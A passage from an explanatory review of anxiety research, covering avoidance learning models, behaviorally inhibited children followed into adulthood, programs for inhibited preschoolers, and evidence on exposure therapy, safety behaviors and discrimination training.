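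In *Anxiety sensitivity and intolerance of uncertainty track distinct neurobehavioral dimensions of avoidance*, Berg, Emich and colleagues (2026) combined the ring task with a choice in which avoidance reduced the chance of reward. 58 patients with anxiety-related disorders and 77 healthy volunteers guided a cartoon farmer to his garden. The short road gave the best chance of a good harvest but brought a shock if one particular ring was on the screen. The long road was always safe, but the harvest failed more often. Taking the long road because of a harmless look-alike ring therefore lowered the chance of a good harvest without preventing a shock.

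Avoidance fell less steeply in patients than in healthy volunteers as the rings became less like the threat cue. This was partly because the patients avoided the threat cue itself less, which doesn't fit the simple idea that patients give harm too much weight. The patients' ratings of risk also didn't spread more widely than those of healthy volunteers, although they had in earlier experiments. Berg and colleagues suggest that the long series of trials, or the chance to avoid, may have calmed the patients.

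Even so, across all volunteers, those whose risk ratings spread further also avoided more of the harmless rings (r = 0.42). In patients, but not in healthy people, avoidance of harmless rings also increased with activity in the right anterior insula, a brain region that responds to threats. The evidence for this difference between the groups was modest (p = 0.025), and the researchers tested several such relationships.

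Experimenters can counter generalized avoidance by paying people to approach or by rewarding them for doing something else. In *Transitions from avoidance*, volunteers learned to avoid a threatening signal in one setting, and the experimenters then rewarded other responses to it in different settings. Volunteers later avoided related signals less in new settings than in the original one. But a group that had learned more of the alternative responses did not avoid the signals any less, so the unfamiliar setting itself may have disrupted the avoidance.

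### Ordinary weights and unusual learning

Other experiments find that patients weigh harm much as healthy people do. In one described by Yamamori and Robinson, volunteers moved a figure along a runway towards either an unpleasant picture and sound with some money or a pleasant picture and sound without any. The screen showed what was on offer, so nobody had to learn the chances. People who felt more anxious during the task gave the unpleasant outcome more weight relative to money. Patients with anxiety or depression did not differ from healthy people in this weight, but they were less certain of their choices. As in the coin-and-scream task, the weight was related to how anxious people felt at the time and not to their clinical symptoms.

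Results from experiments with gambles can also be mistaken for evidence of a heavier harm weight. Loss aversion is a tendency to count a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Anxious people's preference for a small certain reward over a gamble on a larger one isn't evidence of unusual loss aversion, because neither option involves losing anything. Yamamori and Robinson report a difference in sensitivity to risk, which the model behind the finding, prospect theory, treats as separate from sensitivity to losses.

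Altered learning could lead someone to give up rewards to avoid harm even if they give harm a normal weight. Yamamori and Robinson describe another experiment, in which a single action could bring both a reward and a punishment. Patients with anxiety or depression learned faster from the punishments than healthy people did. The large meta-analysis of anxiety and depression found the same tendency.

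Fast learning need not make a person more fearful on average if she keeps trying, because her threat estimates also fall quickly after good outcomes. But if she stops trying, she has no good outcomes to lower them. Suppose two people both start with a threat estimate of 20% and avoid anything above 50%. One bad outcome raises the estimate to 44% with a learning rate of 0.3 and to 68% with a learning rate of 0.6. The slow learner tries again, while the fast learner stays away and never finds out that she was just unlucky.

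This account conflicts with the results of the coin-and-scream task, in which more anxious volunteers learned more slowly from screams. Yamamori and colleagues mention other work that linked worry to faster learning and physical symptoms of anxiety to slower learning, which might explain the conflict. A simpler explanation is that their measure of the learning rate was poor.

### How reliable the fitted parameters are

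Yamamori and colleagues retested 57 volunteers at least ten days later, with new pictures and new chances of coins and screams. Anxiety ratings, choices and most parameters had reliabilities between 0.4 and 0.77, where 1 would mean that volunteers kept the same positions relative to one another. The learning rate for screams had a reliability of −0.45, so volunteers who learned faster from screams in the first session tended to learn more slowly from them in the second. The link between this learning rate and anxiety also disappeared when the researchers fitted the model by another method, whereas the result for the sensitivity ratio held.

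Researchers often test a model by simulating players with known parameters and checking whether the fitting procedure can recover them. Both the coin-and-scream model and the model of Sharp and colleagues passed this test, with correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between true and recovered values. Because simulated players follow the model by design, the test shows only that the procedure can measure these parameters if people choose the way the model assumes. It doesn't show whether people do choose that way, or whether the same person would have the same parameters a week later.

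Unreliable measurement also weakens any correlation with anxiety. If a fitted parameter and an anxiety rating each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 between them would appear as only 0.15. The relationships in these experiments could therefore be stronger than the weak correlations suggest, although the same noise makes it easier to mistake a chance correlation for a real one.

Fitting a model can also shrink the estimated differences between groups. Mkrtchian and colleagues fitted their best model to patients and healthy people as one population, which pulls everyone's parameters towards a common average. They argue that only a large difference could still show up after this, which counts in favor of their result.

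The parameters also depend on the task, so someone's learning rate in a task that uses screams may be a poor guide to how they learn about social rejection. Yamamori and colleagues suspect their task is more sensitive to how anxious people feel at the time than to any lasting trait.

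## Behaviorally inhibited children followed to adulthood

Psychologists who want to find a lasting trait start with babies, since adults may hold back in a laboratory task because of how they feel that day or because years of anxiety have changed them. In the 1980s, the psychologist Jerome Kagan described toddlers who went quiet, stopped playing or stayed close to their mothers whenever they met something new, a temperament he called behavioral inhibition. Nathan Fox of the University of Maryland later used Kagan's tests on children his group has followed for almost three decades.

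### How researchers identify an inhibited child

Testing can begin at four months. In *Neural Responsivity to Unexpected Stimuli Moderates a Developmental Pathway to Anxiety*, Xing, Eun and colleagues (2026) used Kagan's procedure with 147 babies. They showed each baby mobiles with one, three and six hanging toys for 20 seconds at a time, and played short sentences and syllables such as "ma" and "pa". Observers used videos to rate how much each baby kicked and waved, smiled, and fussed or cried. Babies who both thrash and cry score high on "negative reactivity". About 30% of highly reactive babies later become inhibited.

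At 14 months, a child encounters an unfamiliar adult, a motorized robot and an inflatable tunnel. Observers time how long she takes to approach or make a sound, note how close she stays to her mother, and combine these measures into an inhibition score. Nothing in the room can hurt her, though she has no way of knowing that, so any retreat is a false alarm.

Estimates of how many children are inhibited range from 10–15% to 15–20%, according to *The discrepancies in parent and teacher reports of children's behavioral inhibition*. The share depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Some take the highest-scoring 15% or 20% on a questionnaire. Researchers at a California primate center counted infant monkeys as inhibited if they scored below average on four measures, which gave 18.3% of more than 5,000 animals. *Knowledge of Biobehavioral Organization Can Facilitate Better Science* reports that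 the inhibited monkeys were more likely than others to give up a favorite treat rather than take it from a stranger, even years later.

Many children grow out of behavioral inhibition. Kagan found that only 18% of inhibited infants were inhibited at every laboratory visit up to age seven. In *Stable Early Maternal Report of Behavioral Inhibition Predicts Lifetime Social Anxiety Disorder* (2009), Chronis-Tuscano, Degnan and colleagues therefore looked for children who stayed inhibited.

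### How many develop a disorder

Clauss and Blackford (2012), in *Behavioral Inhibition and Risk for Developing Social Anxiety Disorder*, pooled seven studies and found an odds ratio of 7.59 for social anxiety disorder. They estimated that almost half of inhibited children eventually develop it. If the share is 45%, the odds ratio implies a risk of about 10% for other children, which makes inhibited children between four and five times as likely to develop the disorder. The odds ratio is higher because it exaggerates the difference in risk when an outcome is common. A later meta-analysis of anxiety more broadly found an odds ratio of only 2.80.

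Chronis-Tuscano and her colleagues interviewed 122 adolescents, most of them aged 14 to 16, whose mothers had rated their temperament at up to four ages between 14 months and seven years. The table shows how many had ever had each kind of disorder.

| Disorder | Stable high inhibition (15 adolescents) | Others (107 adolescents) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety disorder | 40% | 15% | 3.79 (1.18–12.12) |
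| Any anxiety disorder | 53% | 28% | 2.93 (0.98–8.80) |
| Any mood disorder | 20% | 14% | 1.53 (0.39–6.08) |
| Any disorder | 60% | 53% | 1.32 (0.44–3.96) |

Nine of the 15 inhibited adolescents had never had social anxiety disorder, and seven had never had any anxiety disorder. Of the 22 adolescents with a history of social anxiety disorder, 16 came from the larger group. The result for social anxiety disorder would not have been statistically significant with one fewer case among the inhibited adolescents. When the researchers counted only current disorders, the groups did not differ significantly, so some of the adolescents had probably recovered.

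The mothers' ratings predicted the disorder, but the laboratory observations and the reactivity test at four months did not. Mothers see their children in many more situations than an experimenter does, but an anxious mother may also overestimate her child's fear, and the study had no data on the parents' disorders. Such bias can't easily explain the whole result, because the inhibited adolescents also rated themselves as more socially anxious.

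Other studies disagree about how large the risk is, and even about whether it exists. *Behavioral Inhibition in Childhood as A Risk Factor* (Garcia-Lopez, Espinosa-Fernández and Muela-Martínez, 2020) reports that among 73 Spanish children, the inhibited ones were almost ten times as likely to have social anxiety disorder two years later. But in an older cohort that Chronis-Tuscano and colleagues cite, both very inhibited and very uninhibited three-year-olds had more psychiatric disorders at 21, mainly depression, and inhibition had no specific link to anxiety. A reasonable summary is the estimate in *Understanding the Emergence of Social Anxiety in Children with Behavioral Inhibition* (Fox, Buzzell and colleagues, 2020) that nearly 60% of inhibited children never develop social anxiety disorder.

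### What inhibited children are like as adults

The longest of Fox's follow-ups began with 165 infants recruited between 1989 and 1993. *Infant behavioral inhibition predicts personality and social outcomes three decades later* (Tang, Crawford and colleagues, 2020) compared their behavior in the laboratory at 14 months with questionnaires that 109 of them filled in at age 26. The group probably overlaps with the adolescents in the table, so the study is not independent evidence.

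Infants who were more inhibited tended to become more introverted adults, with a standardized coefficient of 0.34, according to Healio's *Behavioral inhibition in infancy predicts introverted personality in adulthood* (2020). The coefficients were 0.23 for poorer social functioning with friends and family, and 0.20 for anxiety and depression. If inhibition were the only predictor, these coefficients would mean that it accounted for about 12% of the variation in introversion and 4% in anxiety and depression.

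Inhibited infants also had fewer romantic relationships in the ten years before the last survey, but inhibition did not predict whether they were in a relationship at 26, how much education they had, or whether they had a job. Tang and colleagues conclude that such people are "by and large able to function effectively in society" (quoted in PsyPost's *Infants who show heightened behavioral inhibition become introverted and reserved adults*).

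In a newer study, *Early Childhood Behavioral Inhibition Predicts Altered Social and Emotional Functioning*, Hawes, Olino and Klein (2025) repeatedly surveyed young adults about their feelings and social contacts in daily life. Simply Psychology's *Childhood behavioral inhibition and adult emotional functioning* gives the sample as 330 people whom the researchers had first assessed at age three and again at 18. Those who had been inhibited as young children saw other people as often as the rest did, but found it less rewarding and felt more anxious after uncomfortable encounters. Someone who gets little pleasure from a party may therefore stay at home even if she neither overestimates the danger nor gives it too much weight.

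Filippi, Massera and colleagues (2025) add in *Early-life neural correlates of behavioral inhibition and anxiety risk* that inhibited children who never receive a diagnosis still have trouble with their peers. Counting only diagnosed disorders therefore misses some of the harm.

### What might turn temperament into a disorder

Researchers have concentrated on how inhibited children pay attention, how they react to their own mistakes, and how their parents treat them.

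Filippi and colleagues report that by adolescence, inhibited children pay more attention to signs of threat than other children do. Noticing these signs quickly could raise a child's estimate of danger, because she would spot the one frowning face in a friendly class. But most of the evidence is correlational, so anxiety could also have caused the heightened attention to threat.

Xing and colleagues looked for something similar much earlier in life. They played four-month-olds a long series of tones in which one in ten had a different pitch, and measured how each baby's electrical brain response changed at the odd tone. Highly reactive babies tended to become inhibited, and inhibited babies to become anxious toddlers, only if this change was more negative than usual. An earlier cohort had shown the same pattern. But both results were only just significant (p = 0.04), and only 64 babies had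 inhibition scores. The odd tone was also merely unexpected, so the finding concerns sensitivity to change and not necessarily attention to danger.

The evidence on mistakes comes from Fox's long-running cohort. According to PsychiatryOnline, 115 participants at age 15 saw strings of letters such as SSHSS and had to name the middle letter as quickly as possible. Within milliseconds of a wrong answer, electrodes on the scalp record a dip in brain activity called error-related negativity. Inhibition at 14 months predicted anxiety and depression at 26 only in people who had a large dip at 15. The researchers suggest that these people monitor themselves so rigidly that it interferes with their social lives.

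The researchers measured the brain response 11 years before the outcome, which strengthens this evidence. But half of all people with social anxiety disorder develop it by about 13, so some participants may already have had it when they were tested. The result also comes from one small cohort, and it doesn't show that making people less sensitive to their errors would protect them. Too little sensitivity may also be a problem, since the US National Institute of Mental Health press release *Infant Temperament Predicts Personality More Than 20 Years Later* links a smaller dip to impulsivity and substance use.

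Protective parenting could maintain a child's fear by depriving her of evidence against it. If her father picks her up whenever the robot moves, she never finds out that it is harmless. A child's fear may also make her parents more protective.

The evidence that parenting changes whether inhibited children become anxious is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Aaron, Caley and Kiel (2024), in *Parenting as a Moderator of the Relation Between Child Inhibited Temperament*, reviewed 39 analyses from ten articles, all on Western and mostly white, middle-class families. They found some evidence that overprotection makes inhibited children more likely to have symptoms of social anxiety, but none that any parenting style makes them more likely to have a disorder. Three of the articles followed the same 202 Australian children and included 14 tests of whether parenting changed the effect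 of temperament. Only one test was significant, and chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 tests.

Friends and siblings may also matter. *Peer and familial influences on the association between behavioral inhibition and trajectories* (Politte‐Corn, Myruski and Buss, 2026) tracked social anxiety in American adolescents for four years. The link between inhibition and the course of social anxiety depended on close friends' support for girls and on family conflict for boys. Only 96 of the 150 adolescents took part after the first year, so the sex difference needs confirmation.

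*Behavioral Inhibition* (Pérez-Edgar and Guyer, 2014) also raises the possibility that inhibition is the first stage of the disorder, rather than a separate temperament that something else turns into one. The two are hard to tell apart by their symptoms, since questionnaires about shyness and social anxiety cover much the same behavior. But a diagnosis also requires distress or impairment, and if inhibition were an early stage of the disorder, most children would never go beyond it.

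### Programs for inhibited preschoolers

Several programs intervene before school age. Cool Little Kids, the most studied, teaches parents to be less protective and to encourage their child to approach new things. Others train the children's social skills through supervised play, and the Turtle Program works with both parents and children.

Ooi, Dodd and colleagues (2022), in *The efficacy of interventions for behaviourally inhibited preschool-aged children*, pooled ten randomized trials with 1,475 children aged three to seven. All the effects in the table except the last are in standard deviations. A negative number means children in the program did better than those outside it.

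| Outcome | Who judged it | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Independent observers | −0.13 | −0.63 to 0.38 |
| Inhibition | Parents | −0.64 | −1.00 to −0.27 |
| Inhibition | Teachers | −0.69 | −1.02 to −0.36 |
| Anxiety symptoms | Parents | −0.47 | −0.83 to −0.12 |
| Anxiety disorder | Diagnostic assessment | Risk ratio 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

A risk ratio of 0.75 means that if 40 in 100 children would have had an anxiety disorder without the program, 30 would have one with it. Parents who have spent weeks on a program may expect to see improvement, so their ratings probably overstate the benefit. Independent observers saw little change, although the interval is wide enough to include a useful effect. The children may have remained wary of strangers but coped better.

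These results are better evidence about treatment than about prevention. Five of the trials aimed to reduce diagnoses, and in three of those at least 90% of the children already had an anxiety disorder at the start. The pooled results also cover no more than a year after the program, so they can't show whether it changes a child's chances of having a disorder at 15 or 26. Ooi and colleagues cite the largest trial, with 545 children, as an example of inconsistent benefits.

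Even so, the trials of parent programs are better evidence than the correlations that parenting matters, because parents were randomly assigned to the training. The trials can't show which part of the training helped, because the parents learned to be less protective and their children also got more practice at facing what they feared, which is the basis of exposure therapy.

### Gray's behavioral inhibition system

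Behavioral inhibition as a temperament is different from the behavioral inhibition system, a brain mechanism that the British psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed everyone has, whether timid or bold. In Gray and Neil McNaughton's 2000 version of the theory, the system becomes active when goals conflict, typically when an animal wants to approach something that might hurt it.

The behavioral inhibition system interrupts an animal's behavior, makes it more alert and directs its attention to the possible danger. It also gives the possible harm more weight, so an animal that can't resolve the conflict tends to retreat. A separate system produces flight and freezing when the animal only wants to get away. The smell of a cat puts a rat in conflict, while the sight of one makes it flee. Gray based the distinction partly on anti-anxiety drugs, which reduce hesitation in conflict tests such as the Geller-Seifter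 test but have much less effect on flight from an immediate danger.

Kagan's and Gray's ideas both involve a "setting" for caution, but in different senses. Kagan's temperament describes how readily a child withdraws from unfamiliar things compared with other children, but does not explain why she withdraws. In Gray's theory, the setting is how easily a conflict activates the behavioral inhibition system and how strongly that system then holds back behavior.

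A sensitive system of the kind Gray described could produce Kagan's temperament. A toddler who reaches for the robot, stops and reaches again is probably torn between curiosity and fear, while one who only wants to leave the room is not in conflict. Timing how long each takes to touch the robot might give them the same score. An observer also can't tell from the score whether a child thinks the robot is likely to hurt her or would mind being hurt more than other children would. Perhaps she treats anything unfamiliar as dangerous, which would be an unusually broad form of overgeneralization.

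Many adult questionnaires labeled "behavioral inhibition" are based on Gray's theory, so a high score on one doesn't show that the person was an inhibited child.

### When inhibition helps

Inhibition also has benefits. In 1995, Avshalom Caspi and Phil Silva found that New Zealand children whom examiners had rated inhibited at age three were less impulsive, less aggressive and less drawn to danger at 18. In 1997, Margaret Kerr and colleagues reported that Canadian boys whose classmates saw them as inhibited were less likely to become delinquent, even if they were also disruptive.

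The benefits may not last or may not appear everywhere. In Fox's cohort, inhibition in infancy was not linked to impulsive or antisocial problems at 26. The evidence that anxious people have fewer fatal accidents is also weak.

The harm from behavioral inhibition depends partly on the child's other traits. In *Behavioral Inhibition Places Preschoolers at Risk for Reduced Social Competence*, inhibited children had poorer social skills only if they also had certain other temperamental traits.

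How inhibited children fare also depends on how other people respond to them. In a 2005 paper, Xinyin Chen and colleagues compared groups of Shanghai schoolchildren from different years. In 1990, shy children were popular with their classmates, did well in their schoolwork and often became leaders. By 2002, classmates tended to reject shy children, who were also more likely to be depressed. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to China's move to a market economy, which led people to value assertiveness more. Shyness is not quite the same as behavioral inhibition, but the comparison shows that a level of caution can become a disadvantage when the surroundings change. A psychologist who calls a child's caution "set too high" is therefore also making a judgement about where and when she is growing up.

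## Exposure therapy and discrimination training

The programs for inhibited preschoolers are based mainly on exposure therapy, in which a therapist helps a patient repeatedly face something safe that she has been avoiding. Adults usually receive it as part of cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT). Discrimination training, a newer and much less tested method, teaches people to notice how a harmless thing differs from a dangerous one. The two treatments target different mistakes, so their results may help show which mistakes keep people avoiding safe things.

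### One bus ride

The Association for Psychological Science's *Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations* gives the example of a patient with social anxiety who fears she will panic on the bus. An exercise for her would have four steps.

1. She and her therapist write down a prediction that the bus ride can prove wrong, such as "I will get a heart attack and die". "I will be very anxious" won't do, because it describes an emotion, and nobody could check "something bad will happen". She rates how threatening she expects the ride to be and how probable the heart attack is, both from 0 to 100%.
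2. She takes a crowded bus and leaves her phone alone. Using the phone to distract herself would be a protective habit, which psychologists call a "safety behavior": something a person does to prevent, escape or soften a harm she expects.
3. She compares what happened with what she predicted. Her heart may have pounded the whole way, but she didn't have a heart attack.
4. She revises her estimate and takes it into the next exercise.

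Suppose her estimate starts at 60% and her learning rate is 0.3. Three uneventful rides would lower it to 42%, then 29%, then 21%. But if she used her phone during the rides and believed it kept her heart calm, she would learn only that she is safe with a phone.

Pittig and his colleagues used records like hers to link changes in patients' threat estimates to the results of treatment. This is the most direct clinical evidence that exposure works by giving patients new evidence, but recovery may also make it easier for patients to revise their predictions.

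An experiment can show the direction of cause and effect by varying how wrong people's expectations are. In *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning*, online volunteers first learned that a cue led to something unpleasant. During extinction, when the cue appeared without the unpleasant outcome, the experimenters led some volunteers to expect that outcome more strongly than others did. By the end of the first day, the volunteers with higher expectations found the cue less threatening. The simple learning rule predicts that they would correct their expectations more, but not that they would end up lower than the others (at a learning rate of 0.3, one safe trial reduces an expectation of 80% to 56% and one of 40% to 28%). The result fits better with the theory that extinction adds a competing association, if surprise strengthens that association. However, a difference at the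 end of one day doesn't show lasting recovery.

### How many patients improve

The largest recent figures cover psychotherapies of all kinds, not only exposure. *Absolute and relative outcomes of psychotherapies* (Cuijpers, 2024) reports the share of patients who responded, which in such trials usually means that their symptoms fell by at least half.

| Disorder | Patients who responded to psychotherapy | 95% interval |
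|---|---|---|
| Panic disorder | 38% | 33–43% |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 36% | 30–42% |
| Social anxiety disorder | 32% | 29–37% |
| Specific phobia | 32% | 23–42% |

For all four disorders, patients in therapy responded significantly more often than patients in control conditions. But roughly two thirds of the patients in therapy did not respond, and some of those who did would have improved without it.

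Remission, meaning the patient no longer has the diagnosis, is a stricter standard. *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy for Internalising Symptoms in Children and Adolescents* pools four studies of 408 young people in ordinary clinics. After CBT, 68% no longer had their main anxiety diagnosis, compared with 55% after other treatments. The ratio was 1.24, but its interval, 0.89 to 1.73, includes 1, so CBT may have had no advantage.

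Young people who don't get better with a first treatment often do with a second. *CBT and pharmacotherapy after nonresponse for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders in youth* reports that 49% were in remission after a second course of treatment with CBT, and 67% in the three studies with a later follow-up. Remission on a waiting list or a placebo is generally no higher than 20 to 27%, though those rates come from other trials. The 49% is also doubtful, because the paper gives a range of 57% to 67% for the six individual rates, and their average can't be lower than 57%.

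*Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* estimates what each ingredient of CBT contributes by comparing therapies that contain it with therapies that don't. The analysis of response covers 55 studies and 3,275 patients. Muscle relaxation and virtual reality exposure both seemed to lower the odds of a response. Relaxation might do this because patients use it as a protective habit whenever they feel afraid, but the analysis can't show whether that is the reason.

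Exposure therapy can frighten patients, and they may drop out of it somewhat more often than out of other therapies, but the evidence is uncertain. About 20% of patients drop out of psychotherapy in general, according to three earlier meta-analyses that *Drop‐out rates in animal‐assisted psychotherapy* uses as a benchmark. For PTSD, *The relative efficacy of bona fide psychotherapies for post-traumatic stress disorder* compares exposure with other genuine therapies and finds a dropout ratio of 1.22 (0.90 to 1.67). If 20 in 100 patients left the other therapies, about 24 would leave exposure, though the data are also consistent with anything from 18 to 33.

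In panic disorder, dropout was if anything slightly lower when therapy included exposure to real situations. *When Attempts to Help Backfire*, a review of treatments for young people, cites two trials that compared exposure-based CBT with traditional CBT or relaxation, and neither found a difference in dropout. Patients who can't bring themselves to begin may be missing from such figures. For example, *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, a study of panic disorder with agoraphobia, excluded people who completely avoided the exercises.

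### Protection from extinction

Avoidance removes the evidence that could correct it, as happens in the fox model when a fox stops digging. A protective habit can do the same even when someone still faces the situation they fear. Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this in the laboratory in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*. Their volunteers learned that a cue led to an electric shock and that pressing a button prevented it. The experimenters then turned the shocks off and kept showing the cue. One group could still press the button, while the other could not.

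In the final test, none of the volunteers had the button. Those who had also gone without it earlier had lost their fear, as measured by their skin conductance and their ratings of how likely a shock was. Those who had been able to press it still expected a shock and still sweated at the cue. Lovibond and colleagues call this "protection from extinction". The volunteers with the button had seen just as many cues without a shock, but they could attribute each missing shock to the button.

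People with anxiety disorders often protect themselves from things that were never dangerous. *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* (van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of doing this. Students saw squares in three colors. One was usually followed by a shock with a loud tone, and the other two never were. After the students had learned to cancel the shock with a button, half of them could press it for one of the two harmless squares. Later, without the button, these students rated a shock after that square as more likely than the control group did. Their estimate had not changed since before they had the button, while the control group's had fallen. The two groups' skin conductance did not differ.

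Van Dis and colleagues analyzed data from 68 of the 100 students who took part. They excluded the others, who had not learned which square was dangerous or had seldom pressed the button when they could. When those students were included, the groups still differed in the final test, but no longer in how much their estimates had changed.

The researchers combined this experiment with two earlier ones, for a total of 213 people. About a quarter of those who had protected themselves from the harmless cue became more afraid of it, compared with almost nobody in the control groups. One possible reason is that people adjust their beliefs to fit their behavior, so someone who keeps pressing the button concludes that there must be a reason to press it.

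Some experiments do not find the effect. Wong and Pittig (2021), in *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*, let volunteers choose how much protection to use, at a cost, and did not find the group difference they had expected. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, rats that had previously avoided a threat lost their fear as readily as rats that had not.

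### Whether patients should drop protective habits at once

If protective habits block learning, therapists should presumably get patients to stop them from the first session, and many do. The classic clinical evidence comes from Salkovskis (1999), in which patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia spent 15 minutes in a situation they feared and either kept up their protective habits or stopped them. When they repeated the behavior test within two days, those who had stopped were less anxious and believed less in the catastrophe they feared.

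Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran argue in *Safety behaviour* (2008) that a complete ban on protective habits goes too far. They accept that these habits can interfere with therapy, but think that "judicious use", especially early on, can help. A patient who would never enter a room with a spider might do so in thick gloves, and leave the gloves off later. In *Effects of safety behaviors on fear reduction during exposure*, 43 people who feared spiders faced one with or without such aids. Fear fell by about the same amount in both groups. Those with aids approached the spider faster, though they seem to have lost a little of their progress by the follow-up a week later.

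*The use of safety seeking behavior in exposure based treatments* pooled 20 studies from both sides of the dispute. Getting people to drop their protective habits improved the result by 0.31 standard deviations (interval −0.04 to 0.66) compared with exposure in which they behaved as they normally would. Adding such habits worsened it by 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37) against the same baseline. Both estimates suggest that the habits make exposure less effective, but neither is statistically significant.

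The most direct test is a later trial by Blakey, Abramowitz and colleagues (2019), *A randomized controlled trial of the judicious use of safety behaviors*. They assigned 60 adults with a severe fear of spiders to four sessions of exposure, either without protective habits or with judicious use of them. Both groups improved a great deal and kept their gains for a month, with no significant difference between them. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference, of around 0.7 standard deviations. The groups also did not differ in how acceptable or tolerable they found the treatment. These results are awkward for both critics of the habits and their defenders, whose main argument is that the habits make therapy easier to bear.

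Part of the disagreement may come from treating all protective habits alike. In *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018), habits that made the harm impossible prevented extinction, while habits that only made it milder prevented extinction in only some volunteers. This makes sense if exposure works by testing predictions. Someone who expects a spider to run up her arm can still find out that she is wrong while wearing gloves, because gloves wouldn't stop it. But a passenger who believes that her phone prevents a heart attack can't test her fear of having one while she carries it, even though the phone has no such effect. Whether a habit interferes with learning depends on what the patient thinks it prevents, which a therapist can find out by asking her.

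In *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, Blakey and Abramowitz (2016) review the evidence and call it mixed. They conclude that safety behaviors tend to interfere with treatment, and they advise therapists to phase them out. That is still a fair reading, but the evidence doesn't justify refusing to treat a patient who won't take the bus without her phone.

### Teaching people to tell things apart

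In exposure therapy, the office worker learns that a new lift is safe by riding it. A therapist could also point out how it differs from the one in which she panicked. Therapists already use this second method for PTSD, where harmless sights and sounds can trigger memories of a trauma. Lommen, Duta and colleagues (2017), in *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli*, describe a man who survived a head-on car crash at night. Any bright light against a dark background brought back memories of the crash. In therapy he looked at many such lights and concentrated on how each one, and the place where he saw it, differed from the headlights he remembered.

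Lommen and colleagues tested a simple version of this on 80 healthy volunteers, of whom 78 finished. In each of 30 rounds, half of them saw two figures, one after the other, and decided whether the figures differed in shape, in color or not at all. A buzzer sounded after each mistake. The other half saw the same figures one at a time and matched them to words such as "milk" or "elephant", which required no close comparison.

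Everyone then learned that triangles at one end of a scale from white to black were followed by a shock and that those at the other end were not. Finally, volunteers saw triangles in six intermediate grays, none of which was followed by a shock, and could press the space bar to avoid a possible shock. The table shows how often a typical volunteer in each group would press for each gray, calculated from the researchers' published model estimates.

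| Gray triangle | After discrimination training | After control training |
|---|---|---|
| Most like the safety cues | 4% | 12% |
| Second | 12% | 35% |
| Third | 34% | 65% |
| Fourth | 69% | 86% |
| Fifth | 92% | 94% |
| Most like the threat cues | 99% | 98% |

The trained volunteers avoided the grays closest to the threat cues as much as the others did, but they avoided the middle grays and those nearer the safety cues much less. This pattern is desirable because training that reduced all avoidance equally might also make people careless about real threats.

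The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. It depends on a difference in the shape of the two curves that only just reached statistical significance. The analysis covers only the 66 people who had clearly learned which triangles brought shocks. The researchers had not measured avoidance before the training, so the groups may have differed from the start. Pressing the bar also had no downside, so the experiment didn't test whether people would stop giving up rewards to avoid a shock. And the volunteers had practiced on the same shades that appeared in the test, whereas a patient needs a skill that carries over to lights or lifts she hasn't seen before.

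Surprisingly, the trained volunteers avoided less even though they expected shocks from the grays just as much as the others did. Lommen and colleagues suggest that two showings of each gray may have been too few to change what people expected. They also describe an earlier experiment in which practice at spotting small differences in outline and size reduced the spread of fear in ratings of risk, but not in startle. Both experiments were small, and they found benefits on different measures.

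*A scoping review investigating the use of exposure* describes the closest thing to a clinical test, an experiment in which 49 socially anxious students relived a stressful experience in their imagination. Those who focused on what was distinctive about the experience became less distressed than those who focused on its general features. The students were not patients, and nobody has replicated the result.

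### What a cure shows about the cause

A treatment's success doesn't prove what caused the avoidance. Exposure could help the office worker whether she had overestimated the threat or overgeneralized. So even if new evidence reduces her avoidance, that doesn't prove her threat estimate was too high, which is how Salkovskis and other cognitive theorists would explain it. Improvement after practice at telling things apart doesn't prove that she had overgeneralized, either.

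Suppose she rides the lift in the new building 20 times with her therapist and then accepts the job. If she had overestimated the threat, the rides corrected her estimate. If she had been generalizing from the old lift, the rides gave her experience of the new one to judge it by. If she knew that the chance of an attack was 10% per ride but gave an attack too much weight, she would have had about two attacks in 20 rides. Finding them unpleasant but bearable could have lowered that weight enough for the job to outweigh the risk.

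Her ratings would help to separate these cases. Patients in exercises like the bus ride rate the threat and the probability separately, so the ratings would identify a patient who estimated the probability accurately from the start and improved because the event came to seem less terrible. The kind of event she fears would also help. Nobody overestimates how bad a fatal heart attack would be, so a bus passenger who expects one must be wrong about the probability. Someone who fears blushing in front of strangers may be right that she will blush but wrong about how much it matters.

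The success of other treatments also weakens the inference. Cuijpers (2026), in *Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders*, reports that for most disorders there is no evidence that CBT works better than other therapies. If therapies that aren't designed to test a patient's predictions do equally well, either correcting those predictions is not essential or the other therapies correct them by accident, perhaps because patients who feel better start going out again.

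Belief and avoidance can also change separately. Discrimination training reduced avoidance without changing what people expected. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, found the opposite: after the volunteers' fear had gone, they still avoided when doing so took little effort. The *C*/*H* rule helps explain this. When avoiding is so easy that the response threshold is 1%, someone whose threat estimate has fallen from 80% to 5% should keep avoiding as before. Researchers have often missed such cases because, as *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* points out, most experiments on extinction in people measure fear and give the volunteers no way to avoid.

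The success of exposure shows at most that experience can correct the mistake for many patients, once something gets them to have the experience. It doesn't show how the mistake began, and patients who don't respond may have made a different one. A better test would measure each patient's threat estimates and generalization gradient, then randomly assign patients to exposure or discrimination training. If overgeneralization sustains avoidance in some patients, those with the shallowest gradients should benefit most from discrimination training.

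## A simulated agent with a separate fear system

Unlike therapists, researchers who build a simulated agent know what causes its excessive fear, because they built the cause in, and they can watch its effects. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, which has two learning systems, one of which learns only about pain.

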